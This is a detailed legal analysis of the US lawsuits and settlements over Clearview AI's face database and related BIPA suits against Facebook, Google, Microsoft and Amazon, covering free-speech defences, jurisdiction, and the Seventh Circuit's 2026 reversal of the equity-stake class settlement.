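The fullest academic defence of Clearview came from the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer in *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law* (2020). They argued that the right to speak means little unless it also covers the work that comes before speaking. They relied on a case the ACLU itself had won, *ACLU v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Seventh Circuit refused to let Illinois enforce its consent rule for audio recordings against people who recorded police on duty. They reasoned that if Illinois cannot require an officer's consent to a recording made in public, it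 cannot require consent to the analysis of a public photograph. They also argued that people form mental maps of faces all the time, and that a machine that does the same deserves the same protection.

They also argued that BIPA must face strict scrutiny because it depends on content, since Clearview may freely make faceprints of cats but not of people in Illinois. The argument became weaker when the Supreme Court held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that a rule does not depend on content merely because someone has to look at the content to apply the rule.

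The ACLU replied that if every step towards speech counted as speech, the First Amendment would also protect wiretapping, trespass and identity theft. Volokh and Bambauer accepted that a state can ban wiretapping because it captures private conversations, but argued that Clearview uses only public pictures. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a faceprint made from a public photograph is private.

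The ACLU compares making a faceprint to extracting a DNA profile from a discarded water bottle. Anyone may pick up the bottle, but the profile is not publicly visible. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because strangers can see a face but not a genome. Volokh and Bambauer would say that the measurements were already in the picture. But no human observer could use them to find the same face among billions.

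In *Why Data Privacy Law Is (Mostly) Constitutional* (2015), the law professor Neil Richards had already argued that *Sorrell* did not turn all data into speech, and that most rules on the commercial use of personal data are ordinary business regulation. Volokh and Bambauer see a danger in giving legislators that much freedom. They wrote that the past difficulty of identifying strangers does not give people a right to remain hard to identify, and that the same fears could have led states to ban hand-held cameras. They prefer narrow laws, such as a ban on face recognition near the entrances to doctors' offices.

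EFF took a position between the two sides. It agreed that the First Amendment protects faceprinting, partly because it has long defended people who record the police. But it supported intermediate scrutiny, arguing that Clearview's purpose is purely commercial and its faceprints do not concern any public issue. Volokh and Bambauer objected that newspapers also make money, and that the public has an obvious interest in knowing who committed a crime. That interest applies to the suspect but much less to everyone else in the database, whose faceprints Clearview also had to make and keep so that police could search for the suspect.

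### Would the same reasoning reach a journalist?

BIPA would probably apply to a journalist who made faceprints, because it covers individuals as well as companies and has no exemption for the press. A reporter who used software to measure the faces of Illinois residents in footage of a riot would need written consent from each of them. The Chicago judges based their reasoning on the act of making the faceprint, and the Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the press has to obey laws that apply to everyone.

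The reporter would still have a stronger First Amendment defence than Clearview. A judge who followed EFF's approach might apply strict scrutiny, because the riot is a matter of public concern and the reporter is not selling a database. Under Coleman's approach, the reporter would have to argue that the consent rule restricts too much speech when applied to news reporting. Neither judge had to consider a case like the reporter's.

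Much ordinary reporting would be safe. A journalist can compare two photographs by eye and publish a name. She could probably also publish a match that someone else made unlawfully. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call about a public issue, because he had played no part in the interception.

BIPA does not cover an ordinary search engine that finds pictures by their captions or colours, because it does not measure faces. But Coleman's reasoning could apply well beyond faces. If extracting private information from public material counts as conduct rather than speech, a state might also regulate programs that infer an illness from someone's posts, or an anonymous author's identity from their prose. Some of those programs do harm, and others are research tools. BIPA covers only a short list of body measurements,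 so the judges could uphold it without deciding how far such regulation could go.

### Can Illinois regulate what a company does in New York?

Clearview collected its photographs from New York and kept no servers in Illinois. It argued that the Illinois courts had no power over it, and that Illinois law did not apply to its conduct in any case.

Meyerson rejected the first argument because Clearview had marketed and sold its service in Illinois. A similar argument later succeeded in Vermont, where the company had no substantial business.

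The second argument concerns where the events took place. An Illinois statute applies only to events in Illinois unless it clearly provides otherwise, and BIPA has no such provision. Under *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the events must have occurred "primarily and substantially" in the state. The plaintiffs in the federal case said they lived in Illinois, that Clearview should have notified them there, and that it had contracts with hundreds of Illinois organisations. Coleman thought this was enough for the claim to proceed but left the final answer until after discovery. The question is hard because Clearview did its collecting elsewhere, but allegedly wronged people in Illinois by failing to ask them.

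Clearview also invoked the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far one state can regulate business in others. New York legislators had considered bills like BIPA four times without passing one, and Clearview argued that Illinois should not be able to overrule that choice. Many online photographs don't show where the person lives, so a company might have to follow Illinois law everywhere to obey it. Coleman postponed this question too. The argument lost force in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* to uphold a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

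By October 2020, Clearview had partly separated Illinois from the rest by no longer making faceprints from websites it identified as being in Illinois or from images whose embedded data pointed there. Law Street Media's *Consumers Denied Preliminary Injunction in Clearview AI Privacy Litigation* reports that Coleman took changes like these into account when she refused to order Clearview to stop while the case was under way. But location filters miss many photos of Illinois residents. If a woman from Chicago appears in a friend's holiday picture from Florida, the file probably contains nothing that connects her to Illinois.

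### Exemptions for contractors and online platforms

BIPA exempts contractors working for "a State agency or local unit of government". Clearview told Judge Meyerson that it now served only governments and was therefore exempt, but it did not ask her to dismiss the case on that ground. The ACLU had alleged that Clearview still had private customers, and at that stage the judge had to assume this was true. Clearview planned to raise the exemption after discovery, but the case settled first.

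Clearview also weakened its position by saying in the same document that it had cancelled every contract in Illinois, including those with the police. If "State agency" means an agency of Illinois, as it most naturally does in an Illinois statute, Clearview no longer had the kind of customer that the exemption requires. Clearview could reply that the phrase covers agencies of any state, but that reading would still leave out its federal customers.

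Two other defendants had a better claim to the exemption. Rocky Mountain Data Analytics existed only to give the Illinois Secretary of State access to Clearview's database, and Thomas Mulcaire, Clearview's general counsel, was Rocky Mountain's vice president. But they first raised the point in a reply brief, so Coleman refused to consider it. No known court ruling decides whether the exemption covers Clearview.

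In Vermont, Clearview claimed "near absolute immunity" under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act because other people had posted the photographs. Section 230 generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that others supplied. Judge Toor rejected Clearview's claim in her 2020 ruling on the state's first suit, along with arguments that the state's claims were too vague and that the state lacked standing, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI loses bid to dismiss biometric privacy suit*. Section 230 applies poorly to this kind of case because Vermont objected to what Clearview itself did with the pictures. Toor also held that the First Amendment did not protect Clearview's alleged deception of Vermonters about whether they could have their images removed.

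Clearview presents its search results as other people's material when it invokes Section 230 and as its own speech when it invokes the First Amendment, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about recommended videos, the Third Circuit held that Section 230 does not cover a platform's own expression. Other appeals courts need not agree, but a company that makes both arguments now risks having one used against the other.

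Toor's ruling did not lead to a trial. Vermont's second suit was dismissed in December 2025 and no appeal is known, so Clearview apparently has no case pending in the state.

### California's law against suits that chill speech

California has a statute against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs), which people bring mainly to silence critics. A defendant can ask the judge to strike a claim early by showing that it arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least minimal merit. If the judge refuses to strike the claim, the defendant can appeal immediately, which usually halts the case.

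Clearview used this statute against the activists who had sued it in *Renderos*, arguing that supplying information to the police was protected speech because it contributed to government deliberations. In November 2022, Judge Evelio Grillo refused to strike out the claims. He said the First Amendment gave no right to take someone's likeness and use it for business, according to an announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers in Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected*.

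The California Court of Appeal agreed with the result in May 2025. It found that Clearview's interest was commercial and that selling a face database to police did not further public discussion, Bloomberg Law reported. This seems right as a reading of the statute, because the legislature wanted to protect public debate and a Clearview search gives a private answer to one customer. But the opinion is unpublished, so lawyers generally cannot cite it as precedent in other California cases. The court also decided only whether the special procedure applied, so Clearview can still raise the First Amendment at trial.

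As of July 2025 the jury trial was due to begin on 1 March 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. No change to that date is known. The case would be the first Clearview case to reach a jury, about six years after the activists sued. It has taken this long partly because it spent time in federal court, which sent it back to California in March 2022, and partly because the appeal over the SLAPP motion took two and a half years.

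### Crimes solved and people cleared

Clearview says its database helps police find criminals and identify victims, and some individual examples are convincing. *The New York Times* described a 2019 investigation in which a federal agent tried to identify a man in images of child abuse. A Clearview search found him in the background of a stranger's Instagram photograph. This case shows what scraped pictures can add, because a search of arrest photographs would have found him only if police had arrested him before.

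The newspaper also reported in 2022 on Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged with vehicular homicide after a crash that killed his friend. Conlyn said he had been the passenger. His lawyers used Clearview to identify a passer-by who had pulled him from the car. The passer-by confirmed that Conlyn had not been in the driver's seat, and prosecutors dropped the charge.

These cases show that the tool can do a great deal of good, but not how often it does. No known public count compares Clearview's correct leads with its false ones, or estimates how many suspects the police would have found anyway. The successes that become public are also a selected group, because the police and the company both have reasons to publicise them.

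Courts have given this evidence little weight, partly because the legal tests leave little room for it. Under *O'Brien*, judges consider how important the state's interest is and whether the rule fits it, but not directly how useful the restricted activity might be. The benefit to police could still matter if it persuaded a judge that faceprints concern a public issue and that restrictions on them deserve strict scrutiny, as Volokh and Bambauer argued. In the federal case, Clearview also claimed that its use of people's pictures served the public interest, which is a defence under Virginia's law on the commercial use of a person's image. Coleman rejected this at the pleading stage because the plaintiffs had alleged that Clearview built the database for profit and that its conduct was unconnected to public affairs.

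She gave the benefits more attention when she approved the class settlement in 2025. She noted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people, but she was also concerned about excessive surveillance and racial inequity. On appeal, Hamilton wrote that weighing these considerations was a task for "the political branches". Illinois legislators had already done some of that weighing when they exempted government agencies and their contractors from BIPA.

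## What have the American settlements with Clearview achieved?

So far, the settlements have closed Clearview's database to most private customers, but the people whose faces are in it have received no money. The ACLU's May 2022 settlement, which limits who may search the database, is still in force. A larger settlement in the federal class action promised people a share of Clearview's value, but the Seventh Circuit overturned its approval in July 2026, before anyone was paid.

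### The ACLU settlement

The ACLU and five other groups settled their suit against Clearview in the Circuit Court of Cook County, Illinois, on 4 May 2022, eight months after Judge Meyerson rejected the company's free speech defence. A week later she signed the *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022), which turned the settlement's limits on who can be a Clearview customer into injunctions. The other terms are in the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, which the same court can enforce.

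| Subject | What Clearview agreed to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Private customers | No access anywhere in the country, unless Clearview meets BIPA's consent rules or an exemption applies | Permanent, unless the law changes |
| Individual officials | No access for government employees acting outside their official duties | Permanent, unless the law changes |
| Illinois agencies | No access for state and local bodies, including the police | Until 11 May 2027 |
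| Private bodies in Illinois | No access, even where BIPA would allow it | Until 11 May 2027 |
| Photographs from Illinois | A filter to screen out pictures whose data place them in the state | Until 11 May 2027 |
| Opt-out | A form through which Illinois residents can block pictures of themselves | No end date, but a change in the law could alter it |
| Old faceprints | Deletion of those made before Clearview stopped serving private customers | Due once other lawsuits no longer require Clearview to keep them |
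| Money | $50,000 to advertise the opt-out and $250,000 in legal fees | Paid once |

The nationwide limit on private customers is the most valuable term. A shop in Ohio cannot search the database, even though Ohio has no law like BIPA. The ACLU might not have won such a broad limit at trial. Judge Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois later pointed out that BIPA does not expressly apply outside Illinois, so it would be a weak basis for a nationwide order.

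Clearview gave up little business by agreeing to this, since it had already said it was closing its private accounts. But without the injunction it could have resumed selling to private customers once the publicity died down. The agreement also binds the company's successors. According to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*, Clearview would stop giving free trial accounts to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge.

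Clearview can still make some private sales. BIPA exempts many financial institutions, so Clearview may offer the database to banks outside Illinois now and to banks in Illinois from May 2027. It may also sell companies its face recognition algorithm without the database, according to a summary of press coverage in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA*. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said the company had no plans to supply the database to anyone except government agencies.

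### What the ACLU settlement left untouched

The settlement restricts who can search the database but does little to restrict what goes into it. Clearview claimed more than 10 billion faceprints when it settled, and its collection has kept growing. Chicago's police cannot search it until May 2027, but federal agencies can, even inside Illinois, and so can police in every other state.

The promise to delete old faceprints changed almost nothing. The agreement did not require Clearview to delete the photographs, and the ACLU accepted that the company would recompute the faceprints or had already done so. Clearview said one of BIPA's exemptions allowed this, a claim no court has tested. Clearview also had to keep the old faceprints, unused, as evidence for other lawsuits. It presumably still has them, because the federal and California cases remain open.

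The opt-out offers more to Illinois residents who know about it, but the budget for advertising it came to less than half a cent per resident. To opt out, a resident must send Clearview a photograph of their face. Clearview uses it to block search results that include other pictures of that person, even when the police are searching, and the agreement forbids almost any other use of it. Clearview must also try not to collect new pictures of that person. But it doesn't have to delete the pictures it already has, and it need only act "to the best of Clearview's ability".

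In return, the ACLU and the other groups promised not to sue Clearview again over the same practices. They can ask the court to relax that promise only after the ban on serving Illinois agencies has expired, and only if a new law prevents Clearview from serving them. Other Illinois residents made no such promise, but they cannot enforce the settlement.

Nathan Freed Wessler, one of the ACLU's lawyers, said Clearview could no longer treat people's biometric identifiers as "an unrestricted source of profit". That is fair, though Clearview still profits from them by selling searches to governments. Unless Illinois changes its law, the state's police can become customers again in May 2027.

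### Why Clearview offered a share of its value

The federal class action covered far more people and sought money. Its settlement class included everyone whose face was in the database and who had lived in the United States at any time between July 2017 and June 2024. The official notice, PR Newswire's *If photos or images of your face have been posted*, could have applied to almost anyone with a picture online. Foody (2024) reported in *An AI startup that doesn’t have enough cash to settle* that Clearview did not have the cash to pay so many people.

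The two sides first tried to settle in 2022 with the help of Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge. Those talks failed because the plaintiffs insisted on a large payment. When the talks resumed in February 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a share of Clearview's value instead, and they negotiated for more than six months before agreeing on 23 percent. The share had to be large enough to give the class more than a very small payment for its claims, but not so large that it might drive away the investors Clearview needed to survive.

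Class members would not have become shareholders in the ordinary sense. They would have had a right to money, which could come in one of four ways:

1. Clearview floats on the stock market and pays the class the value of its stake.
2. Clearview merges with another company or sells itself, and pays the class in the same way.
3. The class sells its right to an outside buyer.
4. The class demands cash equal to 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. It has to do this by 30 September 2027.

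Coleman appointed Sidney Schenkier, a retired magistrate judge, as settlement master to choose among these options for the class. He could inspect Clearview's accounts and interview its managers twice a year. The class's stake would shrink, like the founders', whenever Clearview issued shares to new investors. For example, if new investors bought a fifth of the company, the class's 23 percent stake would fall to 18.4 percent, although the company would also have the investors' money.

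Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 was about $225 million, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The estimate was based on confidential company documents. Loevy & Loevy, the lead law firm, titled its announcement *Judge OKs Loevy’s Innovative $51.75 Million Settlement in Clearview AI Class Action*, but Clearview had not promised to pay that sum.

The revenue option was a kind of minimum payment, but the public could not know its size. For it to produce $51.75 million by the deadline, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue over two and a half years. With a hypothetical revenue of $20 million a year, the class would get about $8.6 million. At a hearing in January 2025, a Clearview representative said the company had "not enough revenue to explode yet", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview fights to give away 23% of facial recognition business*.

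### What each claimant would have received

The settlement gave each claimant from Illinois ten shares of the fund, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and every other claimant one. Coleman accepted these ratios as reflecting the strength of each group's legal claims.

Suppose a million people file claims: 100,000 from Illinois, 200,000 from the other three states and 700,000 from elsewhere. The number of shares is then (100,000 × 10) + (200,000 × 5) + (700,000 × 1), or 2.7 million. If the stake pays $51.75 million, each share is worth about $19.17 before legal fees.

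| Invented example | Claimants | Shares each | Payment before fees | Payment after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 100,000 | 10 | $192 | $117 |
| California, New York, Virginia | 200,000 | 5 | $96 | $58 |
| Elsewhere | 700,000 | 1 | $19 | $12 |

The lawyers were to receive 39.1 percent of the fund, or about $20 million. The four people who represented the class could each receive up to $1,500.

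The real payments might have been larger, because few people filed claims. The claims administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid ones. With 125,000 claims in the same proportions as in the example, each payment would be eight times as large, and an Illinois claimant would get about $934 after fees, close to the $1,000 BIPA sets for a negligent violation. But if the class had 200 million members, only about one in 1,600 would have been paid. Everyone who had not opted out would have lost the right to sue over the same conduct.

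Clearview doesn't know the names of most people in its database, so nobody could write to them individually. The administrator instead used online advertisements, sponsored search results and a press release, which it estimated reached 70 percent of American adults. Sixteen people objected and 1,008 asked to be excluded. Coleman counted the lack of opposition in the settlement's favour, but this is weak evidence of approval, because scrolling past an advertisement doesn't show agreement with the settlement.

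### Why there was no injunction

The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's business, which was the most common objection to it. In December 2024, 22 states and the District of Columbia told Coleman that the deal had "severe flaws", according to Bloomberg Law's *States Granted Leave to Oppose Clearview AI Privacy Settlement* (2024). She approved it on 20 March 2025. By July 2025, 24 states and the District were supporting an appeal, Biometric Update reported. The group included both Republican and Democratic states. They wanted an injunction to stop Clearview from using class members' biometric data or, failing that, a way for anyone in the country to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

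The states weakened the case for an injunction by telling Coleman that they did not want to stop the police from using the database. The ACLU settlement had already barred most other customers from using it, so it was unclear what else an injunction should prohibit. Illinois and Virginia, whose residents would have received larger payments, did not join the states' brief on appeal, though California and New York did.

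The request for a national opt-out was more practical. By March 2025 Clearview offered an opt-out to residents of twelve states, including Illinois. Coleman replied that state legislatures had brought about most of those programmes, and that no claim in the lawsuit entitled the rest of the country to one. She therefore could not have ordered a national opt-out after a trial, but the parties to a settlement can agree to things a court could not order. The ACLU obtained a nationwide ban on private customers that way, in a case under an Illinois statute. A national opt-out probably would not have threatened Clearview's business, since few people are likely to use one, but the class's lawyers might have had to accept a smaller stake in exchange.

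The deal would not have prevented states from bringing their own cases. The Vermont Attorney General's Office filed its second suit, which later failed, five weeks after Coleman approved the settlement.

### Should people profit from the practice they sued over?

Two class members from outside the four favoured states, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, took their objections to the Seventh Circuit. Lawyers from the consumer group Public Citizen represented them. The objectors argued that the settlement would "perversely" reward people for the success of a company they accused of breaking the law, according to Biometric Update's *Objectors appeal Clearview’s biometric data privacy settlement approval*. They also quoted a law review comment by Margaret Schaack, who criticised such deals for "transforming victims into shareholders". Wainer's *Take It at Face Value* similarly observed that Clearview's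 success depended on the harms the class had sued over.

The objection is partly that the class would be paid more if Clearview signed up more police forces, which might give the company more money to collect faces. This incentive is trivial for an individual claimant. In the example above, a claimant from Ohio would gain another $12 if the stake doubled in value. But the lawyers would gain another $20 million, which could make them reluctant to support limits on Clearview's business.

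The other part of the objection is that the payment looks more like a licence fee for the use of people's faces than compensation. Compensation normally comes with an admission, a judgment or at least some change in behaviour, but Clearview would have carried on as before and paid people out of the proceeds. A national opt-out would have made the objection much weaker, because anyone who disliked the arrangement could have withdrawn from the database.

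The usual reply is that the class would otherwise have received nothing. Andersen reported that Clearview could not pay a multi-million-dollar judgment and might run out of money before the end of a trial. Some of its lenders had a security interest in its technology, so they would be paid before the class if Clearview went bankrupt. Coleman concluded that without the stake the class might leave court "victorious, but empty-handed". Andersen had helped make the deal and may have wanted it to succeed, but he had seen Clearview's accounts, and the objectors offered no evidence that the company had more money than it said.

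This reply works only for people who want money. One objector, identified in Coleman's opinion as Lee, wanted the company to stop and wrote, "Simply put, I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." But bankruptcy might not have ended the searches, because Clearview's lenders could have taken over the technology or sold it to another company, and the new owner might have kept them running.

It is also hard to design a payment that avoids the problem altogether. If Clearview had agreed to pay $50 million in instalments, it would still have had to earn the money by selling searches, although a fixed debt, unlike a stake, doesn't grow with the business. A stake also leaves the founders and investors with a smaller part of the company's value.

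Hamilton, who wrote the Seventh Circuit's opinion, mentioned Schaack's suggestion of a market in which class members could sell one another their shares of the settlement. Members with moral qualms could then take cash at once. Selling would ease their consciences, but it would not reduce the class's total interest in Clearview's growth, and few people would bother to sell a claim worth $12.

### Why the appeals court overturned the deal

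At the hearing on 28 January 2026, the judges expressed misgivings about the settlement but also pressed the objectors' lawyer to say what alternative would be fair, given the risk of bankruptcy (Bott, *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026) reported that a main issue was whether anyone had properly represented the nationwide class.

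On 13 July the court accepted the settlement's two most criticised features, the lack of an injunction and the payment through a stake in Clearview. It held that an injunction was unnecessary because the ACLU had already obtained much of what BIPA could provide, the nationwide class's own claims were speculative, and Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business model. As for the stake, the court had approved a settlement in *Uhl v. Thoroughbred Technology* (2002) that gave a class its own start-up company, whose future was just as uncertain. Hamilton added that uncertainty could benefit the class, since the stake would be worth more if Clearview did well. He called the moral objections "thoughtful" but gave them little weight because the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated.

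The court overturned the approval because nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would get one share. Every class representative who supported the deal came from Illinois, California, New York or Virginia. They also belonged to the nationwide class, as everyone in the database did, but they had no reason to bargain for the people who belonged only to that class.

In the example, if people from outside the four states received two shares each instead of one, the total would rise from 2.7 million shares to 3.4 million. Before fees, their individual payments would rise from $19 to about $30, while an Illinois claimant's would fall from $192 to about $152. A representative from Illinois would therefore have a conflict of interest, because arguing for this change would mean arguing for a smaller payment to themselves.

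Coleman had dismissed this objection as a general concern without evidence, because the ratios followed the strength of the claims. Hamilton agreed that she was probably right about the ranking. BIPA gives Illinois residents the strongest claims, and unjust enrichment gives everyone else the weakest. But the ranking does not show whether an Illinois claim is worth ten times as much as one from Ohio, rather than four or forty times. The Supreme Court had held in *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997) that groups with conflicting interests within a class need their own representatives. Hamilton followed that reasoning and did not decide whether the ratios were unfair, though he noted that equal shares would have been unfair to people in Illinois.

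Most class members never hear about a settlement, but they lose their claims anyway. Separate representatives, with their own lawyers, are one of the few protections they have against a bad bargain, so requiring them is more than a technicality, even if it means undoing years of negotiation. The requirement need not be very burdensome. Hamilton said one set of representatives could speak for the whole nationwide class, without a separate one for each state.

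### The eight representatives who refused

Representatives are also supposed to keep a check on the class's lawyers, and here that check may have failed. None of the eight original representatives agreed to the settlement. In May 2024, a month before the parties asked Coleman to approve it, four new representatives replaced them.

Loevy & Loevy implied that the eight had refused because their lawyers wanted a different strategy. The firm said those lawyers variously proposed settling for an injunction and spending the available cash on legal fees, litigating until Clearview went bankrupt, or pursuing the companies that had used its database. A lawyer who had left Loevy & Loevy had taken the eight clients with him.

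This could be an innocent explanation, and the first two proposals would have paid people little or no money. The third deserved more attention, since some of Clearview's former customers could afford to pay. Macy's, the only customer named as a defendant, was to be released without paying anything. Coleman thought the claims against Macy's were weak because discovery had shown that it held no face data, and its contract excluded data from Illinois residents.

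Hamilton called the wholesale replacement a potential "red flag". A firm that stands to earn about $20 million from a deal has a strong reason to seek representatives who will accept it. Coleman had noted the change without discussing what it implied. If the parties reach another settlement, she must consider why the eight representatives were replaced and whether their successors are protecting the class or the lawyers' interest in settling. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* also reports this warning.

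The judge will also have to look at Clearview's revenue if a new deal includes a similar cash option. She approved the first deal without estimating how much 17 percent of revenue would be, because only Andersen had examined the figures. Hamilton thought Schenkier would probably have to demand the cash before the deadline if no sale or public offering had happened by then. The class might therefore have received that payment, whose size the judge did not know, instead of the $51.75 million reported in headlines.

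### What has happened since July

No new settlement, or ruling on one, was known as of December 2026. The latest event recorded in Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* is the case's return to Judge Coleman's court. The Seventh Circuit left the parties free to negotiate a quite different settlement. They could keep the stake and add an opt-out, or drop the stake.

Clearview's lawyer told the appeals court that the company had been setting money aside from its revenue since Coleman approved the deal in March 2025. Now that the approval is gone, it is unclear whether Clearview must keep doing so. The September 2027 deadline for demanding cash was also part of the old agreement, and a new agreement would need new dates.

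The Illinois subclass is in a weaker legal position than when the parties first settled because, as Sidley describes, the Seventh Circuit has since applied the 2024 limit on BIPA damages, one payment per person, to pending cases. This may not change the bargaining much, since even one payment per person could ruin Clearview.

If talks fail, a trial is still a long way off. When the parties paused discovery in June 2023, they had exchanged documents but had not finished questioning witnesses or started on expert evidence. Coleman would then have to decide whether the case could proceed as a class action without a settlement. After the pretrial work, the eleven original cases would return to the courts where they began.

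People outside the four states have the most to lose from that outcome. Their unjust enrichment claims would be hard to try together, and hardly anyone would sue alone for a few dollars. But their new representatives will have some bargaining power, because Clearview wants to end its exposure to claims nationwide and cannot do that in a single settlement without them.

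## How have face-data suits against other companies ended?

Large technology companies have mostly settled these suits, often for more than Clearview could pay. Plaintiffs have done best against companies that made faceprints of people in Illinois, stored them on their own servers and could use them to identify people by name. Suits have tended to fail or shrink when one of those facts was missing.

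### Facebook's photo tags

In 2010 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which proposed names for people in newly uploaded photos. The software computed a faceprint from each face and compared it with stored faceprints of the uploader's friends. Three Illinois users sued, saying Facebook had never obtained the written release BIPA requires.

Facebook argued that the users had suffered no concrete injury, so a federal court could not hear their case. In *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), Judge Sandra Ikuta rejected this argument for the Ninth Circuit, holding that making a faceprint without consent was an injury in itself. She pointed out that courts have long let people sue over intrusions on their privacy without proof of further harm. She also reasoned that once Facebook had someone's faceprint, it could find that person in any of the hundreds of millions of photographs uploaded each day,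 and that the same faceprint might one day identify them in street-camera footage or unlock their phone.

In another court, by contrast, Judge Edmond Chang had ended the federal case of *Rivera v. Google* in December 2018 because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury. He had earlier held that BIPA could cover faceprints made from photographs.

Facebook also argued that it had made the faceprints outside Illinois, since none of its data centres was there. Ikuta thought legislators had probably meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the processing happened elsewhere, but she left the final answer to the trial judge. The users could still sue as a class because the answer could be the same for all of them. She also refused to break up the class on the grounds that the damages might be enormous, because nothing in BIPA suggested that legislators wanted to limit them.

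In January 2020 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal, and the company soon agreed to settle for $550 million. It raised the sum to $650 million after the trial judge, James Donato, questioned whether the first offer was enough. He approved the settlement in February 2021. The class had about 6.9 million members, so even at $1,000 each Facebook could have owed $6.9 billion, more than ten times what it paid.

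### What claimants received

Google, TikTok and Snap also settled, for much less.

| Company | Disputed feature | Settlement | Payment to an Illinois claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Tag Suggestions | $650 million | About $397 |
| Google | Grouping of faces in Google Photos | $100 million | About $95 |
| TikTok | Alleged collection of face data and other personal data | $92 million | About $167 |
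| Snap | Lenses and filters that alter faces | $35 million | $58 to $117, estimated before payment |

The size of each payment depends largely on how many people file claims. Only about 22 percent of Facebook's class filed one. If everyone had, each person would have received less than $95, even before legal fees. TikTok's settlement covered users nationwide and included other data as well as face data. Claimants outside Illinois received about $28, a sixth of the Illinois payment, because they had no claim under BIPA.

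Google settled in an Illinois state court, where plaintiffs need no concrete injury, so Chang's ruling did not matter. Snap's defence was that its lenses located features such as eyes and noses to draw on them, and did not identify anyone. It settled in 2022, before an appeals court had ruled on such an argument.

### A faceprint that could not identify anyone

That ruling came in a second case about Tag Suggestions. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. The trial judge ruled against him partly because Facebook could not get consent from every stranger in its users' photographs.

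Judge Ryan Nelson (2024) rejected that reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. BIPA protects "a person's or a customer's" face data, so a company can owe duties to people it has never dealt with, even if that is impractical. This part of the ruling is bad for Clearview, which also cannot ask the strangers in its photographs for consent.

Zellmer still lost, because the court held that BIPA covers a scan of face geometry only if it can identify a person, and that Facebook's face signatures could not. When a friend uploaded a picture of him, Facebook computed a signature, which is a string of numbers, and compared it with stored faceprints of the friend's Facebook contacts. It deleted the signature within a fraction of a second. Facebook stored faceprints only of its users, so it had none of Zellmer. A product manager testified that nobody could work back from the numbers to a face.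 Zellmer replied that a signature could predict someone's age and sex, although Facebook's software had matched him to a woman. Nelson answered that age and sex only narrow down who someone might be.

This reasoning is weak because face recognition identifies people by comparing one faceprint with another that already has a name attached, not by turning numbers back into a face. When one of the uploader's friends appeared in a photograph, Facebook used the same kind of signature to name them. Whether the numbers identify someone therefore depends on what else the company holds, and Facebook held nothing on Zellmer. The quick deletion also matters, because a company that kept such signatures could match them later.

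The two Facebook rulings conflict less than they seem to. Ikuta was considering users whose faceprints Facebook had stored, and she had to accept their account of the technology. Zellmer had little evidence for his claims, and he needed it by the time his case reached the Ninth Circuit.

Law professor Eric Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, expected BIPA suits to slow down a lot if other courts followed *Zellmer*. But he noted that the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, is not usually seen as the leading authority on an Illinois law. The ruling offers little help to Clearview, which keeps its faceprints and sells the ability to identify people with them.

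### A research collection used outside Illinois

Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents, sued Microsoft and Amazon over photographs they had posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Yahoo, which owned Flickr at the time, had released about 100 million pictures from the site's users in 2014. Researchers at IBM took a million of them and measured the faces to help others make face recognition less biased. IBM gave the collection, called Diversity in Faces, to researchers who promised not to identify anyone with it. It included 61 of Vance's photographs and 24 of Janecyk's, some of which showed other people.

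The Western District of Washington's *Vance v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022) describes how little Microsoft did with the collection. A contractor in Washington state and an intern in New York each looked at it, and neither was interested in IBM's measurements. The contractor downloaded it to test face recognition software and found the pictures unsuitable. The intern looked through it for about half an hour and rejected it because it did not have several pictures of the same person facing the camera.

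Judge James Robart ruled for Microsoft without a trial because the relevant events had not happened "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. The plaintiffs lived there and had uploaded their photographs there, but Microsoft had no dealings with them. Robart thought it made no difference that Microsoft might have stored encrypted pieces of the collection in a Chicago data centre, because the consent rule governs how a company acquires face data, not where it later stores them.

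He ruled for Amazon on the same day and for the same reason. Any work its researchers did with the collection would have taken place in Washington or Georgia, according to Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*. The plaintiffs' unjust enrichment claims failed too, because neither company had used the collection in its business.

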